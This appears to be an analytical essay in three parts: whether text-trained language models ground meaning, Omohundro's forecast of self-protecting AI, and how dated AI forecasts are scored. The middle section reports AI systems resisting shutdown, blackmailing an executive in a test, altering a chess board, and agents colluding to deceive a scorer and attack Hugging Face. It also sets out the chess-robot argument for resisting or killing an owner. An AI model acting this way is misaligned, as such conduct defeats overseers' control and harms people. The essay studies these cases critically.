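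Chatbots now give sensible advice about the bear, usually telling the person not to run, to back away slowly, to hold up the sticks to look bigger, and to fight back if the bear attacks. Bender and Koller had said that such a task requires an accurate mapping between words and real things. So either the task doesn't require one, or the models have something that serves the same purpose. Bender and Koller held that the amount of text was irrelevant, so they can't easily object that the web is full of advice about bears while the octopus heard only two people chatting. A problem that nobody has written about would be a better test, and the coconut catapult was presumably meant to be one, though they gave no way to score the answers.

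Models can also predict what programs will do. In 2024 researchers from MIT and Meta showed GPT-4 800 short Python functions and asked what each would return for a given input. It was right 81 per cent of the time when it reasoned step by step. Bender and Koller had accepted that code on GitHub includes tests that pair inputs with outputs, and that a learner able to recognise them would have partial grounding, so this result does not contradict them.

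Bender and Koller said in advance that one result would seem to contradict their conclusion. A translation system trained on separate texts in two languages, with no translated pairs, would have to do as well as a system trained on such pairs. But they added that this result could also mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. Language models now translate well, but they don't meet the condition because their training text includes translations. Google researchers found more than 30 million translated pairs in the training data for one model, PaLM.

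The specific predictions did badly. The general claim that a text-only learner would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test" has not been refuted, but only because nobody said how sensitive the test must be. Warnings about machines that are "capable enough" have the same weakness. The definition of meaning has not been refuted either, since a system's answers cannot refute a definition. But the octopus story was supposed to show that a lack of meaning would show in behaviour, and it is much less convincing now that text-trained systems give the help that the octopus could not.

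### Colour words and compass points

A more direct approach is to look for the structure of the world in what a model has learned from text, as Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues did with colour in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021). They started from 330 colour samples that 51 people had named, and kept the 18 most common names. They located each name in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. Then they took the lists of numbers that BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, use to represent the same words.

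One test measured whether colour names that are close together in a model are also close together in colour space. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. When the researchers placed every colour word in the same set of simple sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA scored 0.24 and 0.23. The agreement is weak but probably not due to chance, because it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. FastText, a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, also scored 0.23, so this level of agreement doesn't require a large language model.

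The other test fitted a linear map from the models' numbers to the colour space. Its result looks much stronger than the first test's but is weaker evidence. The best maps explained 76 to 78 percentage points more of the variation than maps to scrambled colours did, but simple counts of neighbouring words reached 70 to 72. Abdou and colleagues also represented each sample by averaging the model's numbers for all the names people had given it, and people's choice of names already shows which samples look alike. A map might therefore do well even if the numbers for each word were arbitrary. Quigley and Maynard (2026) make a related point in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, where they argue that a reading device supplied by the researcher is part of the measuring instrument and not of the system.

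Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model could connect its words to a world after seeing a few labelled examples. Their worlds were small grids of zeros containing a single 1. A prompt might show several grids labelled "north" or "east", depending on where the 1 was, and then a new grid for which the right answer was "south". They did the same with words such as "left" and "up", and with colours written as three numbers.

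The model might have memorised such things from the web, so they also rotated the worlds. A person who is lost in the woods and wrongly told that east is north will conclude that west is south. In the same way, a model that has learned how directions relate to one another should do equally well in a rotated world, but badly in one where the researchers have assigned the words at random. GPT-3's first answers for words missing from the examples were correct at these rates:

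| Words | True world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing among the relevant words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, up and so on | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | Under 1% |

GPT-3 was wrong at least seven times in ten, even with generous scoring that counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". But its results followed the pattern that Patel and Pavlick had said a real mapping would produce. The four GPT-2 models they tested, which were at least a hundred times smaller, performed close to chance on directions.

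Bender and Koller could say that the labelled grids supplied some of what text alone lacks, and that a grid typed as zeros and ones is still only text. Both points are fair. Yet GPT-3 correctly named directions missing from the examples about twice as often as guessing would, though still less than half the time, so it had learned something from text about how directions relate to one another.

### Asking a text-trained model to see

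Later work found that the wording of a prompt matters. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave picture captions to Qwen3 models, which they describe as trained only on text. They told each model to imagine seeing or hearing what the caption described, had it write a continuation, and averaged its internal states as it wrote. For each of 1,024 captions, they found the ten other captions that the model represented most similarly. They compared these with the ten pictures that a vision model, trained only on images, represented as most similar to the caption's own picture.

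Telling the largest Qwen3 model to "see" increased its overlap with the vision model and reduced its overlap with a model trained on sounds. Telling it to "hear" did the reverse. One caption was the name of a Thai-style fried rice dish. Without a cue, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the captions closest to this one were about other things from Asia, including a species of lizard. When told to see, the model wrote about rice, omelette and sauce, and the closest captions were about other foods.

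The effect depended on appropriate descriptions. It shrank when the researchers removed sensory words from the model's text, and adding random visual words to the captions also made the match worse. The practical benefit was small. Asking a Qwen3 model to imagine the scene raised its score from 64.78 to 67.14 when it answered yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can learn perceptually grounded representations from text and only need the right cue. Their results support a weaker claim, that the model had learned how people describe the look of things and could use those descriptions to group things roughly as a vision model does. A well-read person who had never seen the dish could do that too.

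### Where models and people differ

Models do worse in studies that compare them directly with people. Psychologists have asked thousands of people how strongly they experience various things through each sense. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2025 study by Xu and others found that text-only models matched such human ratings best on qualities unrelated to the senses or movement, and fell short on sensory and motor ones. Someone who accepts Bender and Koller's argument should expect this result.

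If missing senses caused the shortfall, models trained on pictures and sound should do better. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) asked four OpenAI models to rate how strongly 3,611 words relate to sight, hearing, touch, smell, taste and sensations inside the body. For example, GPT-4o gave "teatime" 4.4 out of 5 for taste and 1.8 for hearing. GPT-4's and GPT-4o's ratings both matched people's well, although the models overrated some words on several senses at once and relied on loose associations. GPT-4o, which handles images, sound and video, was no better grounded than GPT-4, which handles only text and images.

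That comparison can't show whether images help, because both models had them. OpenAI has not disclosed the models' sizes, so Lee and colleagues guessed from the prices that they were similar in size. The ratings also measure grounding only indirectly, since a clever reader could work out from language alone that teatime involves taste.

Abstract words produced a larger gap. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) repeated an experiment in which people listed four properties or situations for words such as "justice". They tested 21 models on 293 words and sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social life, and associations with other words. Then they checked whether models and people used each category for the same words. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, while they estimate that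 the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.97. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91.

All the models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned feelings less often, and larger models were not reliably closer to people. But when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate 751 nouns on a list of 14 qualities, such as colour, emotion and morality, the best model scored 0.76, compared with a human figure of about 0.89, and larger models did better. So the models could report that a word has to do with emotion, but they seldom mentioned emotion unless asked about it.

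Developers train chatbots to give useful, impersonal answers, like those in a reference book, and this explains the gap more simply than the idea that the models don't know what "justice" means. A person who defined justice without mentioning feelings could still understand it. Chlapanis and colleagues attribute the gap to training on text prediction and doubt that more text will close it. Since the frontier models among the 21 can also process images, the result suggests that adding images has not closed it either.

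### Correct definitions, wrong uses

The findings about sensory words fit Bender and Koller's theory best, but the strongest evidence on their side may be a result that has little to do with the senses. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that explain a concept correctly and then misuse it. In one example, GPT-4o explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly answered that its own line did not rhyme.

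The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time, but even after defining a concept correctly, they often failed to recognise examples of it, produce new ones or edit an example to fit.

The argument behind the experiment applies to tests in general. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a student who answers a few "keystone" questions correctly has almost certainly grasped it. If a machine can misunderstand the concept in ways no person would, correct answers to the same questions are no longer good evidence that it understands. Many benchmarks borrow questions written for people, so a high score might be weaker evidence of understanding than it appears.

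Bender and Koller had recommended a similar test. They said that conventional meaning does not depend on the task, so researchers should check whether a system that seems to have learned a meaning can use it in several tasks. The models of early 2025 did poorly by that standard. Students also recite definitions they can't apply, as a defender of the models can point out, but a student who can explain a rhyme scheme this clearly can usually follow one.

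The result gives less support to Bender and Koller's explanation. Rhyme depends on sound, so a model trained on text might well struggle with it, but concepts in game theory don't, and a lack of contact with the world doesn't obviously explain why a model would misapply them. Some of the models had also learned from images. And the result is a failure rate, which better models might reduce, whereas Bender and Koller claimed to have found a limit in principle.

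### Two obstacles to a clean test

Bender and Koller's claim covers only systems trained solely to predict text. They explicitly allowed that a model might learn some meaning from pictures, from records of successful conversation, or even from reading tests that mark one sentence as following from another. Nearly every major chatbot now falls outside their claim, because its developers have trained it further on images, on people's ratings of its answers, or on tasks with a checkable result. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, use "LLM" (large language model) for systems that process images, code or commands to other software.

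The strongest systems are poor evidence about text alone, because they also learn from pictures and feedback. A follower of Bender and Koller can credit either one when a current chatbot answers the bear question well, and a critic can't blame a lack of pictures if it answers a question about colour badly. BERT and GPT-3 are weaker systems but much better test cases, so the experiments of 2021 and 2022 still matter.

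Adding pictures also doesn't guarantee that a model connects them with words. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, gave vision-language models pictures and text that disagreed, and many of the answers copied the text. They also tested a robot controller. In a scene where only the instruction showed which task to do, it followed the instruction in 97 per cent of trials. It never did so in trials where the layout also identified a task, because the layout had been enough in training and the controller had not learned to use the words there.

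Quigley and Maynard propose that anyone who claims a system is grounded should state in advance what counts as the right meaning, which parts belong to the system, and how it acquired those parts. Under their proposal, researchers would then switch off the part that supposedly carries the meaning to see whether performance drops, and test the system on word combinations that are new to it. This would make claims easier to compare. But outsiders can seldom check how a commercial model acquired its parts, because companies publish little about their training data.

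The other obstacle would remain even if a company trained a new model on nothing but text. People who can see wrote most of that text, and they wrote "orange" near "sunset" because of what sunsets look like. If the model learns how colours relate, one side will say that text was enough, and the other that the model relied on what the writers had seen. Nobody can remove every trace of sight from ordinary language. Researchers could delete every sentence about colour, but if the model then knew nothing about colour, that would show only that it had not read about it.

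People born blind are the closest natural comparison to a system that learns only from text. Xie and Alanwar report that what blind people learn from language about the appearance of animals mostly matches what sighted people know, except on colour. Blind people don't learn from text alone, since they can touch a cat and talk with people in the same room. Still, few would say that a blind zoologist doesn't know what "zebra" means, so knowledge of how things look can come from other people's descriptions.

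### Grounding achieved, borrowed or not needed

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that language models have already achieved some grounding. In Xie and Alanwar's survey of the debate, Anders Søgaard argues that a learner can probably work out what words refer to from raw text, because the patterns in which words occur together are stable across languages and senses. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a language model without a body can meet the conditions for referring to things. The results on colour and directions support this view as far as structure goes. But GPT-3 did just as well when the researchers turned the compass by 90 degrees, so the structure it relied on fits several worlds equally well and can't by itself make "north" mean north.

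Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that the people who wrote the text supply what the models lack. Their diagram shows two routes to a claim about the world. In one, a person consults what others have written and interprets it. In the other, a model receives a prompt and produces a string, which a person then interprets. Only the person also has direct experience of the world. Floridi and his colleagues conclude that language models get around the symbol grounding problem, rather than solving it, by using content that people have already grounded.

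The diagram makes the position clear but adds little evidence for it. Floridi and colleagues deliberately leave out what happens inside a model, so no discovery about a model's internal structure could change their conclusion. Borrowed grounding may also be better than it sounds. Putnam pointed out that a man who can't tell an elm from a beech still means elms when he says "elm", because other people can tell them apart. If he can borrow the word's reference from experts, anyone who says a language model can't needs to argue for it. One possible argument is that the man, unlike a model, intends to use the word as the experts do and could go and look at a tree.

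The remaining view, held by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, is that meaning never required grounding. They argue that meaning lies in the relations among a system's internal states, so a model could learn much of it from text alone. On this view, premise 2 of Bender and Koller's argument is false, and a model's inability to see matters only for the few words whose role depends on seeing. The Potemkin results are especially awkward for this view. If a concept's meaning is its role in a system, the parts of that role should fit together, and they do not in a model that can define a rhyme scheme but cannot follow one.

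## Omohundro's forecast of self-protecting and resource-seeking AI

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable AI would protect itself, guard its goal and gather resources, even if its builders had given it a goal as harmless as playing chess. No system at the time could have tested this prediction. Since then, language models have resisted shutdown in experiments, and hundreds of AI agents have attacked a real company, but people still disagree about whether any of this is what Omohundro predicted.

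### The chess robot

Omohundro (2008) began *The Basic AI Drives* by asking whether building a chess-playing robot could cause any harm. He answered that the robot would be dangerous unless its builders designed it very carefully. The abstract defines a "drive" as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, so the word does not imply that the robot feels an urge.

He assumed that an intelligent system has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. In a ten-minute talk on the paper, which he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the argument went roughly like this:

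1. A system that can change its own software has a reason to improve it, because a single improvement helps with the goal from then on.
2. A careless change might alter the goal itself, so the system also has a reason to study how it works and to state its goal precisely.
3. The precise way to state a goal is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. A system that does not maximise the expected value of some such function can lose resources and get nothing in return.
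4. A system with a different utility function would pursue something else, so the system has a reason to stop anyone from changing the one it has.
5. A robot that is switched off plays no chess, so it has a reason to stay on.
6. Matter, energy, space and time help with almost any goal, so it has a reason to acquire them, whoever has them now.

Omohundro illustrated the third step with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller will keep spending money to go round in circles without ending up better off. Omohundro thought competition removes only the weaknesses that rivals are already exploiting, while a machine examining its own design would try to remove all its weaknesses.

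The fifth step is the most famous, and simple arithmetic shows why it is persuasive. Suppose the robot expects to win 10,000 more games if it stays on, and an attempt to stop its owner has one chance in a thousand of working. On average, the attempt gains it ten more wins than giving in. The robot should therefore resist even when it will almost certainly fail, because it loses nothing it cares about by trying. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro argued that nothing in a simple chess goal counts against murder, so a robot whose owner keeps trying to unplug it has a reason to kill the owner. By the same reasoning, it might rob banks to pay for chess tutors.

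Omohundro's conclusion about self-protection requires a robot that can represent its own plug and plan around a person reaching for it. Deep Blue only chose chess moves, and its program did not represent a plug or an owner, so the fact that it never defended itself is no evidence against his conclusion.

Omohundro allowed some exceptions. For instance, a system might give itself a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would harm it, if showing this desire to its enemies would deter them. He also pointed out that a system's behavior depends heavily on how its builders define success. If a chess robot's goal is to make an internal counter of wins as high as possible, it can raise the counter directly and stop playing chess.

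Omohundro was much less hopeful about keeping such a system from improving itself. He expected it to treat any barrier as a problem to solve, and compared adding barriers to playing whack-a-mole. He proposed giving machines cooperative goals from the start, and in 2013 he also proposed constraining them with laws like those that restrain people.

### What could happen and what probably would

Armstrong and colleagues divided Omohundro's thesis into two claims. The weak claim is that an AI of no special design could end up with these drives. Armstrong and colleagues call this nearly certain, because every step in the argument makes the machine better at the goal it started with. The strong claim is that such an AI very likely would end up with them, and here they found four hidden assumptions:

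1. Advanced AIs would have different motives from a large part of the human race, or else ordinary people would also develop the drives if they became superintelligent.
2. For a system that is not yet fully rational, becoming harder to exploit is worth the risks of becoming a maximiser of expected utility.
3. Real AI systems with utility functions are alike enough for one general claim to cover almost all of them.
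4. They would have the drives very strongly, and would sacrifice anything else to their goals.

The first assumption matters because people seem to be a counterexample to the drives. If an AI could have any motive that a person has, people should have the drives too, yet many make no effort to become more rational, and many turn down powerful careers. These examples are weaker evidence against Omohundro's theory than they seem, because the theory allows people to give up a means for the sake of an end, as someone does when she refuses a promotion to spend more time with her children.

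People are better evidence against the fourth assumption. Almost everybody wants to stay alive and have some money, but few would kill a stranger for either, because they also care about other things. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power may still not destroy its rivals, since it may place at least a modest value on the people who live there. Human self-protection is also weak evidence for Omohundro's argument, because we evolved a fear of death that doesn't depend on reasoning about our goals.

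The second assumption is that a system with circular preferences, like the traveller's, will keep losing money. Armstrong and colleagues observe that a system that could lose money in theory may lose very little in practice. People buy extended warranties, but they seldom fall for the same trick repeatedly. Becoming a strict maximiser is also dangerous, because such a system sacrifices anything its utility function omits. A machine that wasn't sure its utility function included everything it valued might sensibly decide to stay as it was.

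As for the third, any series of decisions maximises some utility function, however strange. Calling a system a maximiser therefore predicts nothing unless we specify what kind of function it maximises. Armstrong and colleagues think that general statements hold mainly for systems with fairly simple goals. The chess robot fits that description, but language models fit it poorly. Nobody writes a utility function for a language model, and its behaviour comes from a huge variety of human writing and later training on many different tasks.

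Armstrong and colleagues also suggest reading Omohundro's paper as a description of a simplified agent, much as supply and demand curves describe simplified buyers and sellers. Designers could then ask how their system differs from the model and whether the difference makes the system safer. This is probably the best use of the paper, though it means no longer treating it as a forecast.

### Gallow's random desires

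Nick Bostrom made Omohundro's idea widely known in 2014 under the name "instrumental convergence". He combined it with the view that a system of any intelligence could have any goal. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepted this view for the sake of argument and asked what follows from it.

Gallow first distinguished two claims that people often confuse. The first is that money, technology or survival would be useful to a system. The second is that it would be rational for the system to pursue them. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop new technology first, since that would delay the milk. Forecasts of danger depend on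 the second claim, and arguments for the first don't establish it.

Gallow then imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Sia gives each way the world might turn out, W, a number D(W) for how much she wants it. The expected utility of an action A is the sum of D(W) × P_A(W) over every W, where P_A(W) is the probability of W supposing she does A. We know nothing about her desires, so our expected value of D(W) is the same for every W, and learning one value doesn't help us predict the others.

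The first result is that, given any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. If her only choice is whether to let someone switch her off, she is as likely to allow it as to prevent it.

With three or more acts, Sia's odds of choosing each one can differ. If the values of D are normally distributed with the same spread, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes. That square root is 1 for an act with one certain outcome and ½ for an act with four equally likely outcomes. An act with a wider spread is more likely to come out best, and also more likely to come out worst, so Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. The lean is fairly gentle in one of Gallow's examples with three acts, where she chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

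This bias doesn't clearly favour survival. If Sia is a disruptive agent, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life. Gallow found two further biases, towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that give her more choices later. The first fits Omohundro's and Bostrom's predictions. The second may favour staying alive in some situations, but Gallow insists that it isn't the same as seeking survival, resources or power. He found no bias towards anything else on Bostrom's list.

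Other philosophers doubt even the bias towards keeping one's goals. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to its goals, because it no longer has that goal. This may be right about what rationality requires, but a chess robot deciding whether to let someone reprogram it still has its old goal, and can foresee that it will play less chess if reprogrammed.

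Gallow's results are a good answer to the claim that intelligence alone makes a machine dangerous, whatever it wants, but a weaker answer to Omohundro's example. Sia's desires are random, so they give no special place to winning games or completing tasks, and in most of the possible cases she isn't trying to get anything done. Developers build systems to get things done, and a system that is off usually can't do them. The strong claim may therefore be more plausible for the goals people actually give machines than for random ones, but it is then a claim about engineering practice and needs evidence from real systems.

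### Experiments on shutdown and replacement

In a later experiment, AI agents behaved a little like Omohundro's chess player. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agents played against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than they were. They occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially when the researchers had told them that they couldn't win by normal play.

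The best-known experiment on shutdown came in July 2025 from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. A language model worked through simple mathematics problems on a computer and was told partway through that the computer would shut down if the model asked for another problem. The model had enough control of the computer to disable the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 prevented shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions didn't tell it to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when they did. The corresponding figures were 9 and 0 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 3 and 0 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

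Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority, because they had been told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them. When the researchers reran the test and told the models that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini no longer resisted. Gemini's written reasoning had also been about finishing the task, and had mentioned survival only as a way to do that.

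Palisade responded by testing clearer instructions of its own, and found that a few models, including o3 and Grok 4, still interfered in some runs. Models also resisted more often when they learned that they would never run again. So unclear instructions explain much of the behaviour, but probably not all of it.

Omohundro's robot resists being turned off because it can't play chess when it is off. A model that disables a shutdown program to finish some sums is doing the same thing on a small scale. Many people took the DeepMind result as a refutation of the self-preservation story, but it counts against the idea that these models value survival for its own sake, which Omohundro never claimed. It also counts against his expectation that a capable system would treat restrictions as problems to work around, since one clear sentence was enough to stop these models.

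In the other well-known experiment, reported in June 2025, Anthropic tested whether 16 models from several companies would resort to blackmail. Each model acted as an email agent at an invented firm and read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Blackmail almost disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict with the model's goal, so the threat, the conflict or both were causing it.

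Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to achieve their goals, and an affair revealed in the inbox just before the deadline resembles the plot of a television drama. A model trained on human writing might simply have continued the story. In an earlier test of Claude Opus 4 alone, the emails described the replacement as sharing the model's values, and it still attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs. A system that protects itself only for the sake of its goal has much less reason to do so when its successor will pursue the same goal. Omohundro did say that a system would be surer of its own commitment than of a copy's, but that hardly seems enough to explain the 84 per cent rate, which fits better with a model acting out a familiar story.

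Another comparison, however, suggests that Claude Opus 4 was not just playing along with an obvious fiction. It blackmailed the executive in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in under 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. If it had been playing along, one might expect the reverse. But the researchers sorted these runs afterwards by what the model had written, and whatever led it to write that the situation was real may also have made it more likely to resort to blackmail.

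Explaining the behaviour as role-play gives little reassurance. An executive whose email assistant blackmails him is no better off if the assistant learned to do so from novels. But the explanation matters for Omohundro's forecast, because a machine that copies fictional characters will be as dangerous as those characters, whether or not self-protection serves its goals.

### The Hugging Face incident

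In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was attacked while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. Nobody had designed the episode to provoke bad behaviour. Two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened, and published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026).

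OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Those that began looking for a way to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as answers. But they believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found the codes, although as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched that check on. So they looked for ways to deceive the scoring system or tamper with their own records. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, and METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers.

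The agents seemed to be pursuing a passing score. To get it, they sought information, access and allies, though no one had told them to. A reader who commented on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, suggested that the problem might be simpler than it appeared. On this account, the system was trying very hard to finish its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This explanation is very close to Omohundro's argument about resources.

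The incident is less helpful on self-protection. Some agents risked failing their own task by joining experiments to get information for the group. This looks like the opposite of a selfish drive, although agents that thought they had already spoiled their chances had little to lose. It also resembles Omohundro's 2013 suggestion that copies of a system might achieve more together than one could alone.

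The incident supports the weak claim about resources more strongly than any experiment, since the stakes were real and nobody had scripted it. The numbers are hard to use as evidence for the strong claim. The 700 attackers were more than half of the agents on the message board but a small fraction of all those OpenAI had started, and nobody knows what the rest would have done if they had found the board. The attackers are also not 700 separate pieces of evidence, because one agent sent hundreds of assignments to the others, and many may have joined because others already had. At least one agent, quoted in the LessWrong version of the report, decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it.

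METR acknowledged that three people could not read all of the more than 1,000 extremely long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. It also acknowledged that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

### Washoe, Nim and the language models

In a paper written a year before the attack, Summerfield and his co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute worried that research on "scheming" was repeating the mistakes of the people who tried to teach language to apes. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend.

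In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimpanzee called Washoe and teaching her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". By 1978 many researchers thought they were close to talking with animals. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, had hoped so too, but he recorded all his sessions with a chimpanzee called Nim and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted Nim. Nim's longest sequence, of 16 signs, was a jumble of requests for an orange. A chimpanzee that kept signing until the food arrived would have produced the same thing. After Terrace published, funding for the field collapsed.

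Summerfield and colleagues blame the ape-language researchers' mistakes on four faults, and find similar ones in the work on scheming. Those researchers badly wanted a spectacular result and had few safeguards against their own bias. They collected striking anecdotes without asking how often such things would happen by chance, and they had no clear theory of what would count as language or what else might explain the signs. In scheming research, the wording of an experiment may have the same effect as the prompting Terrace found. In one study, researchers told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered. If a model then misbehaves, that shows it can misbehave, which Summerfield and colleagues call capability. It shows much less about propensity, the model's tendency to misbehave when nobody pushes it, which is what Omohundro's strong claim is about.

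The comparison is fair to much of the work it covers. METR's report also shows how strong the temptation is. One agent that found the message board wrote "OH MY GOD!", which is hard to read without picturing someone excited, but the words are no better evidence of excitement than a language model's "I feel lonely" is of loneliness.

The two cases differ, however, in ways that help the AI researchers. Nobody could raise Washoe a hundred times to test the effect of one small change, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda could rerun a language model many times with one sentence changed, and they needed only a few weeks to find the flaw in Palisade's test. A mundane explanation also has different implications in the two cases. If Nim was only signing to get an orange, the claim that he had learned grammar was false. If an AI agent breaks into a company only to get a passing score, the claim that it has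 a secret plan of its own is false, but Omohundro's claim might still be true, because he predicted trouble from machines with quite ordinary goals. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because the risk deserves to be taken seriously.

### Telling the explanations apart

Unclear instructions are the easiest rival to test, because researchers can make them clear and see what is left. Three explanations then remain for a system that still resists. It may be protecting itself as a means to its goal, as Omohundro predicted. It may be acting out a story about a threatened machine. Or its training may have rewarded it so often for finishing tasks that it has a habit of getting past whatever is in the way, without any reasoning about the future. They predict different results if researchers change the experiment:

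| Change | Means to a goal | Acting out a story | Habit from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system finishes its task before the shutdown | Resistance stops | May continue | Resistance stops |
| A trusted successor will finish the task | Falls sharply | May continue | Little change |
| The stakes stay the same, but nothing resembles fiction | Little change | Falls sharply | Little change |
| Developers retrain it without rewarding success at any cost | Continues | Little change | Falls sharply |

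The last change is the hardest because only the developers can make it. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations of its causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Answering the first question would help show whether the behaviour was a habit or a plan. The second question is about how strong the tendency is, which was the fourth hidden assumption.

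A clear result in favour of the first column would support only the weak claim, since it would show that one system protects itself for the sake of its goal. Testing the strong claim would require counting how often many different systems protect themselves across many of the goals people actually use AI for. The test would also have to specify a level of ability, because Omohundro said only "sufficiently powerful". His supporters could predict, for example, that once agents can work unsupervised for a month, most of those not specially trained to allow shutdown will resist it during most unfinished tasks, even when clearly instructed to allow it. If such agents let people switch them off, the strong claim would be wrong at that level of ability.

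## Dated forecasts and their scores

Unlike Omohundro, many people have predicted when machines would reach some milestone, and some have also said how likely they thought it was. Their forecasts have erred in both directions, contrary to the common belief that people always expect too much of AI. The field's founders expected too much, but in the early 2020s skilled forecasters badly underestimated progress on tests of language and mathematics.

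### How to score a probability

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 30 per cent chance. Neither rain nor sunshine refutes her. The usual way to judge such forecasts is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In its common form for a yes-or-no question, it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability she gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Her overall score is the average over all her questions. A lower score is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who answers "50 per cent" to everything scores 0.25.

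Respondents to a survey of forecasts for 2025 estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise, from "medium" to "high", its rating of the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median forecast was 30 per cent, according to a review by Epoch AI, and OpenAI did raise the rating. The score for that forecast is (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. It would have been 0.09 if OpenAI had not raised the rating.

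A score of 0.49 on one question doesn't show that 30 per cent was a bad forecast. If the true chance was 30 per cent, a forecaster who said so could expect to score 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. A forecaster who said "no chance" could expect 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0, or 0.30, which is worse. Forecasters can therefore expect their best score when they state the probability they believe, but it takes many questions to separate skill from luck.

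The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting on their own. The median forecasts were 60 and 65 per cent, and both ratings went up, which gives scores of 0.16 and 0.12. The average of the three scores is 0.26, slightly worse than answering "50 per cent" each time. Three questions about one company's ratings are far too few to judge any forecaster. A fourth question, on persuasion, has no score because OpenAI dropped the category.

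### What experts said in 1972

Most older forecasts came without probabilities, so a judge can only ask whether the date has passed. In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie published the results of a survey from the year before of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, from a project that studies AI forecasts, notes that it is unclear whether Michie ran the survey himself. Sixty-three people said how long they thought it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the numbers:

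| Years from 1972 | People |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

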